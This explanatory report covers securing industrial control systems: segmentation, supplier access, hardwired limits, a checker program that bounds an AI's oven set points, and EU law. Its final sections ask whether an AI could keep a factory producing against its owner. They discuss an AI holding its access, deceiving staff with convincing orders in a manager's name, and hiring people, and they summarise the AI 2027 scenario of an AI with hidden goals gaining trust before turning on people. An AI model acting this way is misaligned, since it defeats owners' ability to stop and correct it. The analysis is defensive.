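A list of equipment helps an owner find and disconnect forgotten modems, though it blocks nothing by itself. It should cover the controllers, their software versions, the laptops that can reprogram them and every connection. Making the list takes staff time but barely interrupts production, as long as nobody runs an aggressive network scan that disrupts old controllers. Lists go out of date and miss things. For example, a radio link inside the plant may give outsiders a way in without appearing on any network diagram. *Defending Against an Active Threat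 to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* warns that owners who depend on outside contractors may not realise their PLCs are exposed.

Taking every controller off the public internet stops intruders who look for easy targets anywhere, such as those who attacked American water utilities in July 2026. The NCSC wants all connections to start from inside the OT network. An outsider who needs access logs in to an intermediate computer in a separate buffer zone, and that computer relays the session. This is less convenient for technicians who used to connect directly. The protection fails if someone fits a new modem to save a trip, so the NCSC recommends continually scanning all the company's internet addresses, including unused ones. Removing controllers from the public internet also doesn't protect them from an infected laptop that a technician carries in.

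Segmentation limits how far an intruder can spread. On an undivided network of 50 devices, an intruder who controls one can try to contact the other 49. If the owner divides the network into five zones of ten, the same intruder can try to contact only nine others directly. The NCSC suggests going further where possible, so that a sensor can communicate only with its own controller. Some firewalls can also distinguish commands that read a value from commands that change it, which lets a reporting system collect tank pressures without being able to alter them.

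Before segmenting a network, engineers have to work out which data production needs, and a wrong firewall rule can stop a line just as an attack can. Segmentation usually weakens over time because nobody removes temporary exceptions. It may also explain only part of the slower intrusions that SANS found, since companies that segment well probably have other good security practices too.

A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, so a wrong setting can't open a return path. The NCSC advises against installing two diodes in opposite directions to get two-way traffic, because software on the plant side then has to process whatever arrives from outside.

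### Supplier access and program changes

A thief with a stolen password can use a supplier's remote link 8,760 hours a year when it is always on. If staff open the link only when needed, say for two hours a month, it is available for 24 hours a year, or 0.3% of the time. The NCSC also recommends one well-maintained gateway for all suppliers instead of a separate link for each.

A supplier can't fix a fault remotely at 3 a.m. unless somebody at the plant opens the link, which can delay repairs. An intruder who already controls the supplier's computer can also wait for the next session. Contracts should therefore cover what happens when the link has to stay shut, including how soon a technician will come in person.

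Requiring local approval for program changes protects against anyone who breaks in through a remote connection. Many PLCs have a key switch for this. In one position the PLC accepts new programs over the network, and in another it refuses them, though it may still accept new set points. If a remote fix has to wait 20 minutes for a technician to reach the switch, a stopped line that normally makes 600 phones an hour loses another 200. The switch gives no protection if staff leave it in the position that accepts new programs, as they had on the safety controllers in the Triton case. A tired employee may also approve a change without understanding it.

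Staff can regularly compare the program in each PLC with an approved copy to catch unapproved changes. The Siemens advisory also recommends looking for changes that have no matching work order. Maintenance periods need particular care because the security team may have turned off some alerts and an intruder's change can look like part of the planned work.

### Why a hardwired limit is harder to get past

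With a bounded set point, the controller rejects any new target outside a set range. This stops typing errors and crude sabotage and takes little work, although an engineer has to adjust the range for each new product. However, the range is often a number in the same PLC program it is supposed to restrain. An intruder who rewrites the program can therefore override the limit, as happened at one American site in 2026, and a programming error can bypass it.

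The high-temperature trip on the heated tank works differently. Electricity for the heater has to pass through the PLC's relay and then through a separate temperature switch:

heater on = PLC command **and** temperature switch closed

At 75°C, a temperature switch opens and cuts power to the heater, whatever the PLC is doing. Neither a network message nor a software fault can close the switch or change its limit. Raising the limit to 95°C requires going to the tank with a tool.

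Hardwired limits can fail for physical reasons. A contact can weld shut, or a technician can bypass the switch for a test and forget to remove the wire. Suppose a switch develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average. With a yearly test, the fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the switch doesn't work about 1% of the time (½ × 1/50). With a test every five years, this rises to about 5%. Tests interrupt production, as do false trips, so managers may be tempted to postpone testing.

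A simple switch also can't detect a dangerous combination of pressure, temperature and flow. Large process plants use a safety instrumented system for that, but its logic computer is programmable, so it needs protection too. Keeping the system separate from the ordinary control network means buying extra sensors, valves and wiring. Owners lose much of the benefit of this separation if they later connect the two so that engineers can view everything on one screen.

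### Manual operation and recovery from clean backups

If an intruder gets through anyway, the owner needs to cut connections without stopping more of the plant than necessary. According to the NCSC, a site with a flat network can only cut every outside link, a segmented site can cut just the affected service, and a site with data diodes can isolate itself and still send readings out. Owners have to build these options before an attack. JLR could not isolate individual plants, so it had to shut most of them down together.

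Manual operation can keep essential equipment working in the meantime, as it did for the pump in Braham. Rehearsing it shows whether the valves still turn, the gauges match the screens and enough people know what to do, though the plant loses some output. For a line too fast to run by hand, the owner should rehearse a safe stop and a restart instead.

Clean backups shorten a stoppage. The staff of the small Polish heat plant used theirs to restore its controllers within hours. A useful backup includes PLC programs, operator screens, recipes and motor drive settings. At least one copy must be disconnected from any network, because ransomware can encrypt the others. The backup must also predate the intrusion. In Lviv the intruders had access for nine months before the heat failed, so a backup from the previous month could already have contained their changes. Staff who keep older versions can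 compare them.

A sensible recovery starts by saving the logs and memory of affected controllers, which the Polish staff lost when they reset their controllers. Staff then restore the safety system and controllers, check the sensors against local gauges, run the equipment without product and reconnect the business systems last. If restoring and checking one PLC takes 30 minutes, two technicians need ten hours for a line with 40 PLCs. Practicing the recovery can reveal problems before an attack, such as the loss of the only compatible laptop.

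### An AI that proposes an oven temperature

The same kinds of limit can contain an AI that the owner has installed. Suppose a bakery cooks chicken pies at 220°C, and an AI proposes a new oven temperature every ten minutes to save gas. Its proposals go to a checker, a short program on a separate controller that the AI has no permission to change. The oven accepts new set points only from the checker, which applies three rules:

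1. If a proposal is missing, out of date or outside the range of 180°C to 240°C, refuse it, keep the present set point and alert an operator.
2. If it is in range but more than 5 degrees from the present set point, clip it to a change of 5 degrees.
3. Otherwise, accept it.

| Time | AI's proposal | Decision | Set point afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 223°C | Accept | 223°C |
| 10:10 | 235°C | Clip | 228°C |
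| 10:20 | 400°C | Refuse | 228°C |
| 10:30 | 226°C | Accept | 226°C |

The checker rejects a proposal of 400°C instead of lowering it to the allowed maximum, because such a proposal suggests that something is wrong with the AI or its data. It also acts only once every ten minutes, because a fast series of small changes would otherwise get around the limit on the rate of change.

The checker can be simple enough to test completely because it doesn't have to model baking or interpret the AI's reasoning. In whole degrees, there are 61 permitted set points and 61 proposals within the range, which makes 3,721 combinations. A computer can try them all in a moment, whereas nobody can test every situation that might lead the AI to make a mistake. The checker also slows adjustment, so even a useful drop from 220°C to 200°C takes four steps.

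Those four steps can also do harm. The range is wide because the oven bakes pastries at 180°C on other days. As a rough model, a pie that goes in at 5°C and bakes for 30 minutes ends up with this temperature at its centre:

centre = oven − 0.674 × (oven − 5)

Suppose the bakery requires at least 70°C, and the AI has learned that cooler ovens use less gas.

| Proposal | Checker's decision | Centre of the pie |
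|---|---|---|
| 220°C | Accept | 75°C |
| 215°C | Accept | 73°C |
| 210°C | Accept | 72°C |
| 205°C | Accept | 70°C |
| 200°C | Accept | 69°C, undercooked |

The checker accepts every proposal because each is within the range and changes the temperature by no more than 5 degrees. A narrower range for pies, 210°C to 230°C, would have stopped the drift.

If the AI also controls the conveyor belt, checking each setting separately isn't enough. The centre of a pie still reaches 72°C if the oven is lowered from 220°C to 210°C, or if the belt runs 5% faster, but only 69°C if both happen together. The checker would need a rule for the combination, or a probe that measures the pies' temperature. A hardwired cut-out for an overheated oven wouldn't help, because the oven is too cool.

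### Official principles for AI in OT

The joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and its partners, dated 3 December 2025, has four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. At the bakery, an ordinary controller already holds the temperature, so the AI is worth adding only if it saves enough gas.

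The agencies want the AI tested on separate equipment before production, logs that distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines, and a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control when it performs badly. For example, the oven could return to its 220°C recipe after three refusals in a row. The agencies also prefer sending data out to the AI over giving it permanent access to the OT network. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

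Their advice to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop is harder to apply. The learned controller at Yokkaichi made about 96 rounds of adjustments a day, and an operator who had to approve them all would probably stop examining them. The plant instead relied on fixed limits and on operators who could take over, and its years of routine operation support that approach for a narrow task. Requiring human approval makes more sense for rare decisions, such as whether to load a new control program.

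People can also lose the skills they need to intervene, and false alarms make this worse. The agencies recommend comparing an AI's false alarm rate with how often the real problem occurs. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and an AI detects 99% of faults but gives a false alarm in 1% of the remaining hours. Operators will get about ten false alarms for each real one, and may start to ignore every alarm.

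Owners are free to ignore both the AI principles and the NCSC's connectivity guidance, and neither document gives figures for how many plants follow it or how much harm it prevents. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* calls the connectivity guidance fairly abstract and argues that the smallest industrial sites generally lack the expertise to understand it. Waterfall promotes one-way hardware as a solution, but its criticism is plausible, because a supplier with ten machines and a part-time IT contractor is unlikely to design a buffer zone from a list of principles.

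Adoption also looks patchy, since few organisations in the earlier surveys had a complete equipment list or could operate manually for more than two days. Evidence that the protections work comes mainly from individual incidents, so it is hard to say how much any one protection reduces losses.

### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Its best-known idea is to group equipment with similar security needs into zones and to control the permitted paths, called conduits, between them. At the lemonade plant, the filler and capper could share a zone, the safety devices could have another, and one conduit could carry production orders in and bottle counts out.

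The owner assesses the risk to each zone and chooses a target security level:

| Level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | Skilled attack with knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Similar attack with much greater resources |

A packing robot might need level 2 and a chemical reactor level 3, so the owner doesn't need level 4 everywhere. Different parts of the series apply to plant owners, system installers and component makers. Part 4-1, for example, covers how suppliers develop their products.

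A certified product can still leave a plant badly protected. The standard distinguishes the security level a product is capable of from the level the installed system achieves, and a PLC's strong access controls don't protect the plant much if the installer leaves them off. The cost of certification is also harder for small suppliers to bear. Companies follow the standard voluntarily unless a customer's contract or a regulator requires it.

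### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws make some of these protections compulsory, mostly for the companies that make machines and software. One of them, the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023), covers new machines. A machine must not create a hazard when another device connects to it, directly or remotely, or when it loses its network connection. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record changes to its software. Where the risks make it appropriate, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

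For machines that learn, the regulation requires something like the oven's checker. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operator may change them in a way that could cause a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

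The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with a direct or indirect connection to a device or network. It also covers components sold separately, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so it applies to a PLC as well as to a finished packaging machine. Under the requirements reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, though a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different settings for a tailor-made product. A factory could use that exception to order a custom-built machine with weaker settings so that it works with old equipment.

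| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for adding the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the machinery rules |

The Cyber Resilience Act dates come from the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Manufacturers already have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. An owner may therefore benefit from faster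 warnings even before buying new equipment.

Industry has tried to delay the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a postponement to December 2027, citing a shortage of experts and the burden of complying twice. IBF Solutions reports that a standard meant to help manufacturers protect machines against corruption was running late. But in autumn 2026, the Swedish research institute RISE's *Webinar* still gave 20 January 2027 as the starting date and listed cybersecurity among the new requirements.

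EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that AI meant only for automation or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. The bakery's gas-saving AI would therefore probably not have to meet the high-risk requirements, even though its mistakes could leave pies undercooked. Food law would still apply to the pies.

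Neither law will quickly change the equipment already in factories. If a plant replaces 5% of its controllers a year, about three-quarters of those running at the end of 2032 will date from before the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties began. Until these older controllers are replaced, protecting them depends mostly on the plant's owner.

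## Three plants assessed, and the case of an AI acting against the owner

How far a remote party could get also depends on the plant. The three plants assessed here are imaginary, but each is typical of its kind.

The machining cell is in a workshop with 30 employees. Six machine tools, fed by one robot arm, cut pump housings from aluminium blanks, and each machine finishes a part every 20 minutes. Before going home, the day shift fills a rack with 216 blanks, enough for 12 hours. The owner can watch and pause the machines by phone, and the machines' manufacturer can load new cutting programs remotely.

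The car plant builds 900 cars a day with 700 robots and two shifts of 1,000 people. Robots weld the bodies and people do most of the final assembly. Seats arrive about three hours before the line needs them.

The chemical unit distils a solvent around the clock. Operators run it from a control room 40 km away, and predictive software picks most of the set points. Raw material and product travel by pipe. Technicians visit when something breaks. The safety system has no link to the control network.

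In the table, "already routine" means the action regularly happens at such plants, with or without the owner's permission. "Plausible" means the connections and equipment would allow it, although it isn't normal practice. "Blocked" means the remote party would need new equipment or people on site. The ratings for operating and repurposing are for a 12-hour run with nobody on site.

| Kind of remote control | Plant | Rating | Deciding barrier | What would change the rating |
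|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | All three | Already routine | None, since each plant sends data out | An inspection finds no outgoing link |
| Stop | Machining cell | Already routine | None, since the owner can pause it by phone | The phone link becomes read-only |
| Stop | Car plant | Already routine | Three hours' stock of seats | The plant builds cars for a week with its business systems off |
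| Stop | Chemical unit | Already routine | None, since remote operators can shut it down | Only someone at the unit can stop it |
| Disturb | Machining cell | Plausible | A probe that measures each part | The probe catches every wrong size in a trial |
| Disturb | Car plant | Plausible | Inspection after each stage | Every program change needs a key at the robot |
| Disturb | Chemical unit | Plausible | Operators and laboratory samples | Operators catch every altered set point in surprise drills |
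| Damage | Machining cell | Plausible | Overload cut-outs in the motor drives | Tests show that the cut-outs act before anything breaks |
| Damage | Car plant | Plausible, one robot cell at a time | Hardwired stops in each cell | Tests show that the stops prevent every harmful collision |
| Damage | Chemical unit | Blocked, for a fire or rupture | Separate safety system and relief valves | Someone connects the safety system to the control network |
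| Operate to specification | Machining cell | Plausible | Blanks in the rack | Remote staff choose and adjust the night's jobs every week |
| Operate to specification | Car plant | Blocked | Manual final assembly | Robots fit wiring and trim through a whole shift |
| Operate to specification | Chemical unit | Already routine | Repairs on site | Records show that technicians step in on most days |
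| Repurpose | Machining cell | Plausible, for parts that fit the clamps | Clamps, tools and blanks | Every new part turns out to need a visit |
| Repurpose | Car plant | Blocked | Dies and grippers made for one model | The plant starts a new model without changing any tooling |
| Repurpose | Chemical unit | Blocked | A column designed for one separation | Spare vessels and valves allow a second product |

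The chemical unit is the easiest of the three to operate remotely, but its column can do only one job. The machining cell is much easier to repurpose, because a machine tool can cut any shape that its program, tools and clamps allow. But an intruder who loaded a program for a different part could make at most 216 of them, and the day shift would find them in the morning.

The car plant has by far the most robots, but it can't finish a car without its workers. The body shop could keep running without workers only until the store for finished bodies was full. At 900 cars in 16 hours, a store with room for 110 more bodies would fill up in about two hours.

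The damage rating for the chemical unit covers only a narrow range of damage. Running the column slightly wrong for months could still clog it without reaching a safety limit.

### Production after the owner says stop

The owner of the chemical unit has agreed to remote operation and can end it. A much stronger claim is that an AI could keep a factory producing after its owner wants it to stop. Five things would have to be true for as long as production lasted:

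1. The AI keeps its access to the controls.
2. The staff can't shut the plant down.
3. Power and materials keep arriving.
4. Someone or something repairs the equipment.
5. The product leaves the site and reaches a user.

If each of these five conditions has a 90% chance of holding through any given week, all five would hold for one week 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and for four weeks 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The 90% figure is invented, and the calculation treats the five as independent. It applies only to an AI that has to secure each condition separately, because an AI that had the owner's trust would get all five together.

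An AI acting against the owner would find it hard to keep its access once the owner noticed. LG Energy Solution cut off its networks at all 15 plants when it detected an attack, and doing the same would disconnect an AI in an outside data centre. The PLCs might hold their last set points for a while, but the AI could no longer adjust them. Software that runs inside the plant's own control system, as Yokogawa's learned controllers do, would keep running after the disconnection. An AI that the owner installed this way is therefore harder to remove than one that broke in, because staff would have to switch its control loops to manual or reload the controllers from a clean copy.

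Staff can stop a plant without the network by opening a breaker or closing a valve by hand. This takes minutes at the car plant, but at the chemical unit someone may first have to drive 40 km. Staff may also hesitate if an abrupt stop would wreck the equipment, as it could in a blast furnace. But staff can shut down even a blast furnace in an orderly way, so hesitation gives the AI hours or days rather than months.

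The power company can disconnect a site from outside, which gives the owner another way to stop the AI. A backup generator would not run the plant for long without fuel deliveries. A plant that uses 5 megawatts needs 120,000 kilowatt-hours a day. At a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, that takes 30,000 litres, so someone would have to send roughly one road tanker every day.

### What a bottle of lemonade needs from other firms

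Materials are an even bigger problem for the AI. The order for 200,000 bottles of lemonade shows how many other companies a simple product depends on. The amounts are based on an assumed 50 grams of sugar and 20 grams of plastic per bottle, and the stock levels are invented.

| Input | Amount for the order | Days in stock | Direct supplier | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 10 tonnes | 6 | Sugar refinery | Beet or cane, fuel, lime |
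| Plastic for bottles | 4 tonnes | 2 | Plastics moulder | Polyester resin, made from oil products |
| Caps | 200,000 | 9 | Another moulder | Polyethylene and pigment |
| Labels | 200,000 | 12 | Printer | Film, ink and glue |
| Carbon dioxide | 600 kg | 4 | Industrial gas company | Often a by-product of a fertiliser plant |

The line can run only until the first of its stocks runs out, which here takes two days. It also needs water, lemon flavouring, cleaning chemicals and spare seals. The finished order weighs more than 100 tonnes and fills about five lorries.

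An AI with access to the planning system could order more plastic. The moulder would deliver as long as somebody paid and nobody told it to stop, so the owner could end the deliveries by calling the moulder and the bank. Controlling the bottling plant's computers also would not let the AI control the resin plant, the oil refinery or the fertiliser works. To run those against their owners' wishes, it would have to meet the same five conditions at each.

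The United States government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses them to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that such an economy would need no human labour. That may be right for all 402 industries together, but a single captured factory would still have to buy from other industries.

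Robot makers also depend on other firms. Chinese makers of humanoids rely on Nvidia's AI chips and software, although they are quickly moving to Chinese suppliers for the hardware, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

### Repair and transport without the owner's staff

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could survive without people. Lee expects companies to keep pairing specialised machines with a person who does the last 1% of the work. Those people can't all be in one place, since a factory that needs something from a mine in Chile needs somebody at that mine. He also worries about the reliability of robots, since one that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't much use for repairing others.

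Cotra thinks the main weakness of today's humanoids is their control software rather than their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing machines useful quite suddenly. The roboticist Brooks (2026) disagrees, predicting in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Brooks has founded several robot companies, including one that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he knows the field well but has a stake in designs other than humanoids.

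Running a plant takes knowledge as well as skilled hands. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip plants, because much of what the workers know about particular machines is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is persuasive for chip plants, where there is a lot of money to be made, but less so for a small firm that makes one kind of valve seal.

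Driverless vehicles could solve part of the transport problem, but they still need people. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks counts at least three people in each food-robot delivery: a loader, a customer who unloads it and a remote operator who can take over. Waymo's driverless taxis also rely on staff for help. When traffic lights failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, the taxis sent more requests than staff could answer promptly, and stationary taxis blocked intersections. Lorries from a captured factory would need similar help, and someone willing to accept the load at the other end.

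The chemical unit needs no lorries because its product leaves by pipe, but whoever owns the tank at the other end can close the valve.

### Hired, deceived or willing people

An AI doesn't need a robot for a job if it can get a person to do it. Waymo pays people about $20 through an app for tasks such as closing a car door that a passenger has left open. The 50-station line discussed earlier would need someone 180 times in 30 days, which would cost $3,600 at $20 a visit. Even at ten times that price, the total of $36,000 would be small compared with what such a line might earn, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the person also has to get into the factory, and an owner who wants to stop production can refuse them entry.

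An AI could get past human checks by deceiving staff, who usually carry out a work order that looks normal. Staff at the small Polish heat plant mistook an attack for a contractor's error. An AI that sent convincing orders in a manager's name might keep a line running for weeks, particularly if the plant already made the product. A new product would be harder to hide, because the people who handle purchases, deliveries and unpaid invoices may ask questions.

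Owners may also hand over authority willingly, which would satisfy all five conditions. This happens in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An AI with hidden goals becomes a trusted adviser to its company and the US government. In 2028 it convinces the military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the government responds by setting up special economic zones where the AI plans the factories. High pay attracts workers, whom the AI directs through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

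The AI in the scenario doesn't have to hold a factory against an owner who wants it back. It avoids an open coup in late 2027 because people could probably still "pull the plug", and instead gains influence by giving good advice. By the time it turns on people in 2030, robots do the work and the AI controls the weapons too.

This scenario is hypothetical and assumes an AI far more capable than any person. The part about delegation is easier to believe than the rest, because owners already hand over control when it saves money. At Yokkaichi, however, the learned controller had fixed limits and an off switch, and it worked well for years with both in place. An owner who keeps those protections can delegate a great deal and still stop the plant.

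Cotra thinks AI systems might control the world well before they are self-sufficient, while people still do key physical tasks. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself if every human died. It would have to maintain its power supply, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres.

That possibility depends heavily on how many people the AI would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions now keep the world's AI running. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group it had coerced or won over. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society through people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks it would take tens of millions, and hopes they would refuse. A conspiracy of that size would be very hard to keep secret, so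 the AI would need their open support.

### How fast robots could multiply

Better robots would make loading, repair and transport easier without the owner's staff, but they wouldn't by themselves stop the owner from cutting the power or the bank from freezing an account. How soon robots could replace people depends on what each robot can do and how many robots companies can build.

| Forecast | Rate | Main assumption |
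|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A million new robots a month by the end of 2028 | Superintelligent AI directs a wartime-style conversion of industry |
| Binder | Physical output doubles about once a year after full automation | AI can do all the work that people do |
| Denain and Rivière | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable", 5 to 10 million plausible | Demand jumps at the end of 2027; people run the factories |
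| Jones and Tonetti | Economic growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 | Automation continues at its past pace, or at the computer industry's |

*AI 2027* bases its estimate partly on car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. If robots could build robot factories at that pace, the robot economy would double about once a year, and faster while it could trade with everyone else. The scenario broadly agrees with work on an "industrial explosion" that the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. Forethought asks how long the world's machines and buildings would take to double if they were used only to extract materials and build more of themselves.

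The million robots a month in *AI 2027* is hard to compare with today's output because the scenario doesn't specify the type of robot. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, or 2.75 million a month, but most are vacuum cleaners. For humanoids, the best starting point is *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that makers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that continued, production would reach about 2 million a year by the end of 2028, a sixth of the rate in *AI 2027*.

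The same trend implies about 21,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 worldwide, which is close to the trend, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) attributes a figure of more than 40,000 from China to the head of an industry body. That would be most of the 50,000 that Morgan Stanley expected from China in the whole year, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). The counts differ by almost a factor of two, so a doubling time calculated from them deserves little weight.

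Production does not show that the robots are useful, either. Li (2026) writes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that mass production has exceeded proven demand, and that it remains to be shown that the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough. Denain and Rivière call the present trend "probably anomalous", partly for that reason.

Their own forecast starts with the supply of parts. A humanoid needs precise gearboxes, called reducers, at its joints. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the design they studied needs six, so current production would supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no one else bought any. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can take less than a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the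 size of Tesla's in Texas.

Denain and Rivière leave out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, and *AI 2027* relies on both. Their figures therefore don't refute the scenario, but they show how much of its robot production those two assumptions have to account for. Even if demand jumps at the end of 2027, they expect manufacturers to spend much of 2028 building factories, while the scenario reaches a million robots a month by the end of that year.

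Binder makes the fullest case that automation alone would produce rapid growth, without any new technology. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If machines could do the work, owners could reinvest nearly everything. Even an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. But growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time.

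A common objection to fast growth is that mines take too long to open. Exploration and feasibility studies typically take more than ten years, planning and permits nearly two more, and construction another two and a half. Supporters of fast growth reply that a large expansion is still possible after a long wait. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be eight times as many after three years, and they could open many mines at once. Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. That addresses the cost of mining better than the delay, since the first few doublings would still have to rely on mines that exist or are nearly ready.

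Economists raise a broader objection. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that the slowest ones, the "weak links", hold back the total. In a simple version of their model with two equally important tasks:

output = 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Here *a* is the amount of the task that machines do and *b* is the amount that people do. If both are 1, output is 1. Raising *a* to 10 raises output to 1.8, and even an infinite *a* raises it only to 2.

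Binder replies that automation frees people to work on whatever is left. If people were needed for only one task in 20, twenty times as many could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when machines will learn the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on decades of American data, which is solid evidence about the past but may be a poor guide to an AI that can learn many tasks at once. Binder assumes such an AI exists and calculates what would follow, so his growth rates are not evidence that it is coming soon.

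Cotra and Lee disagree about that date as well. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, whereas Lee's median estimate is 50 years. If AI depends on 30 million people, as Cotra guesses, and each robot replaces one person, then making 3 million humanoids a year would take ten years to replace them all, even if no robots wore out. It could take about a third of that time if the robots worked around the clock, but they might never replace everyone if they kept breaking down.

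Weak links also affect the contest between an AI and an owner. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because damage to one link can do great harm. An AI that wanted to stop production would have to break only one link. If it wanted to continue production against the owner's wishes, the owner could stop it by breaking one link.
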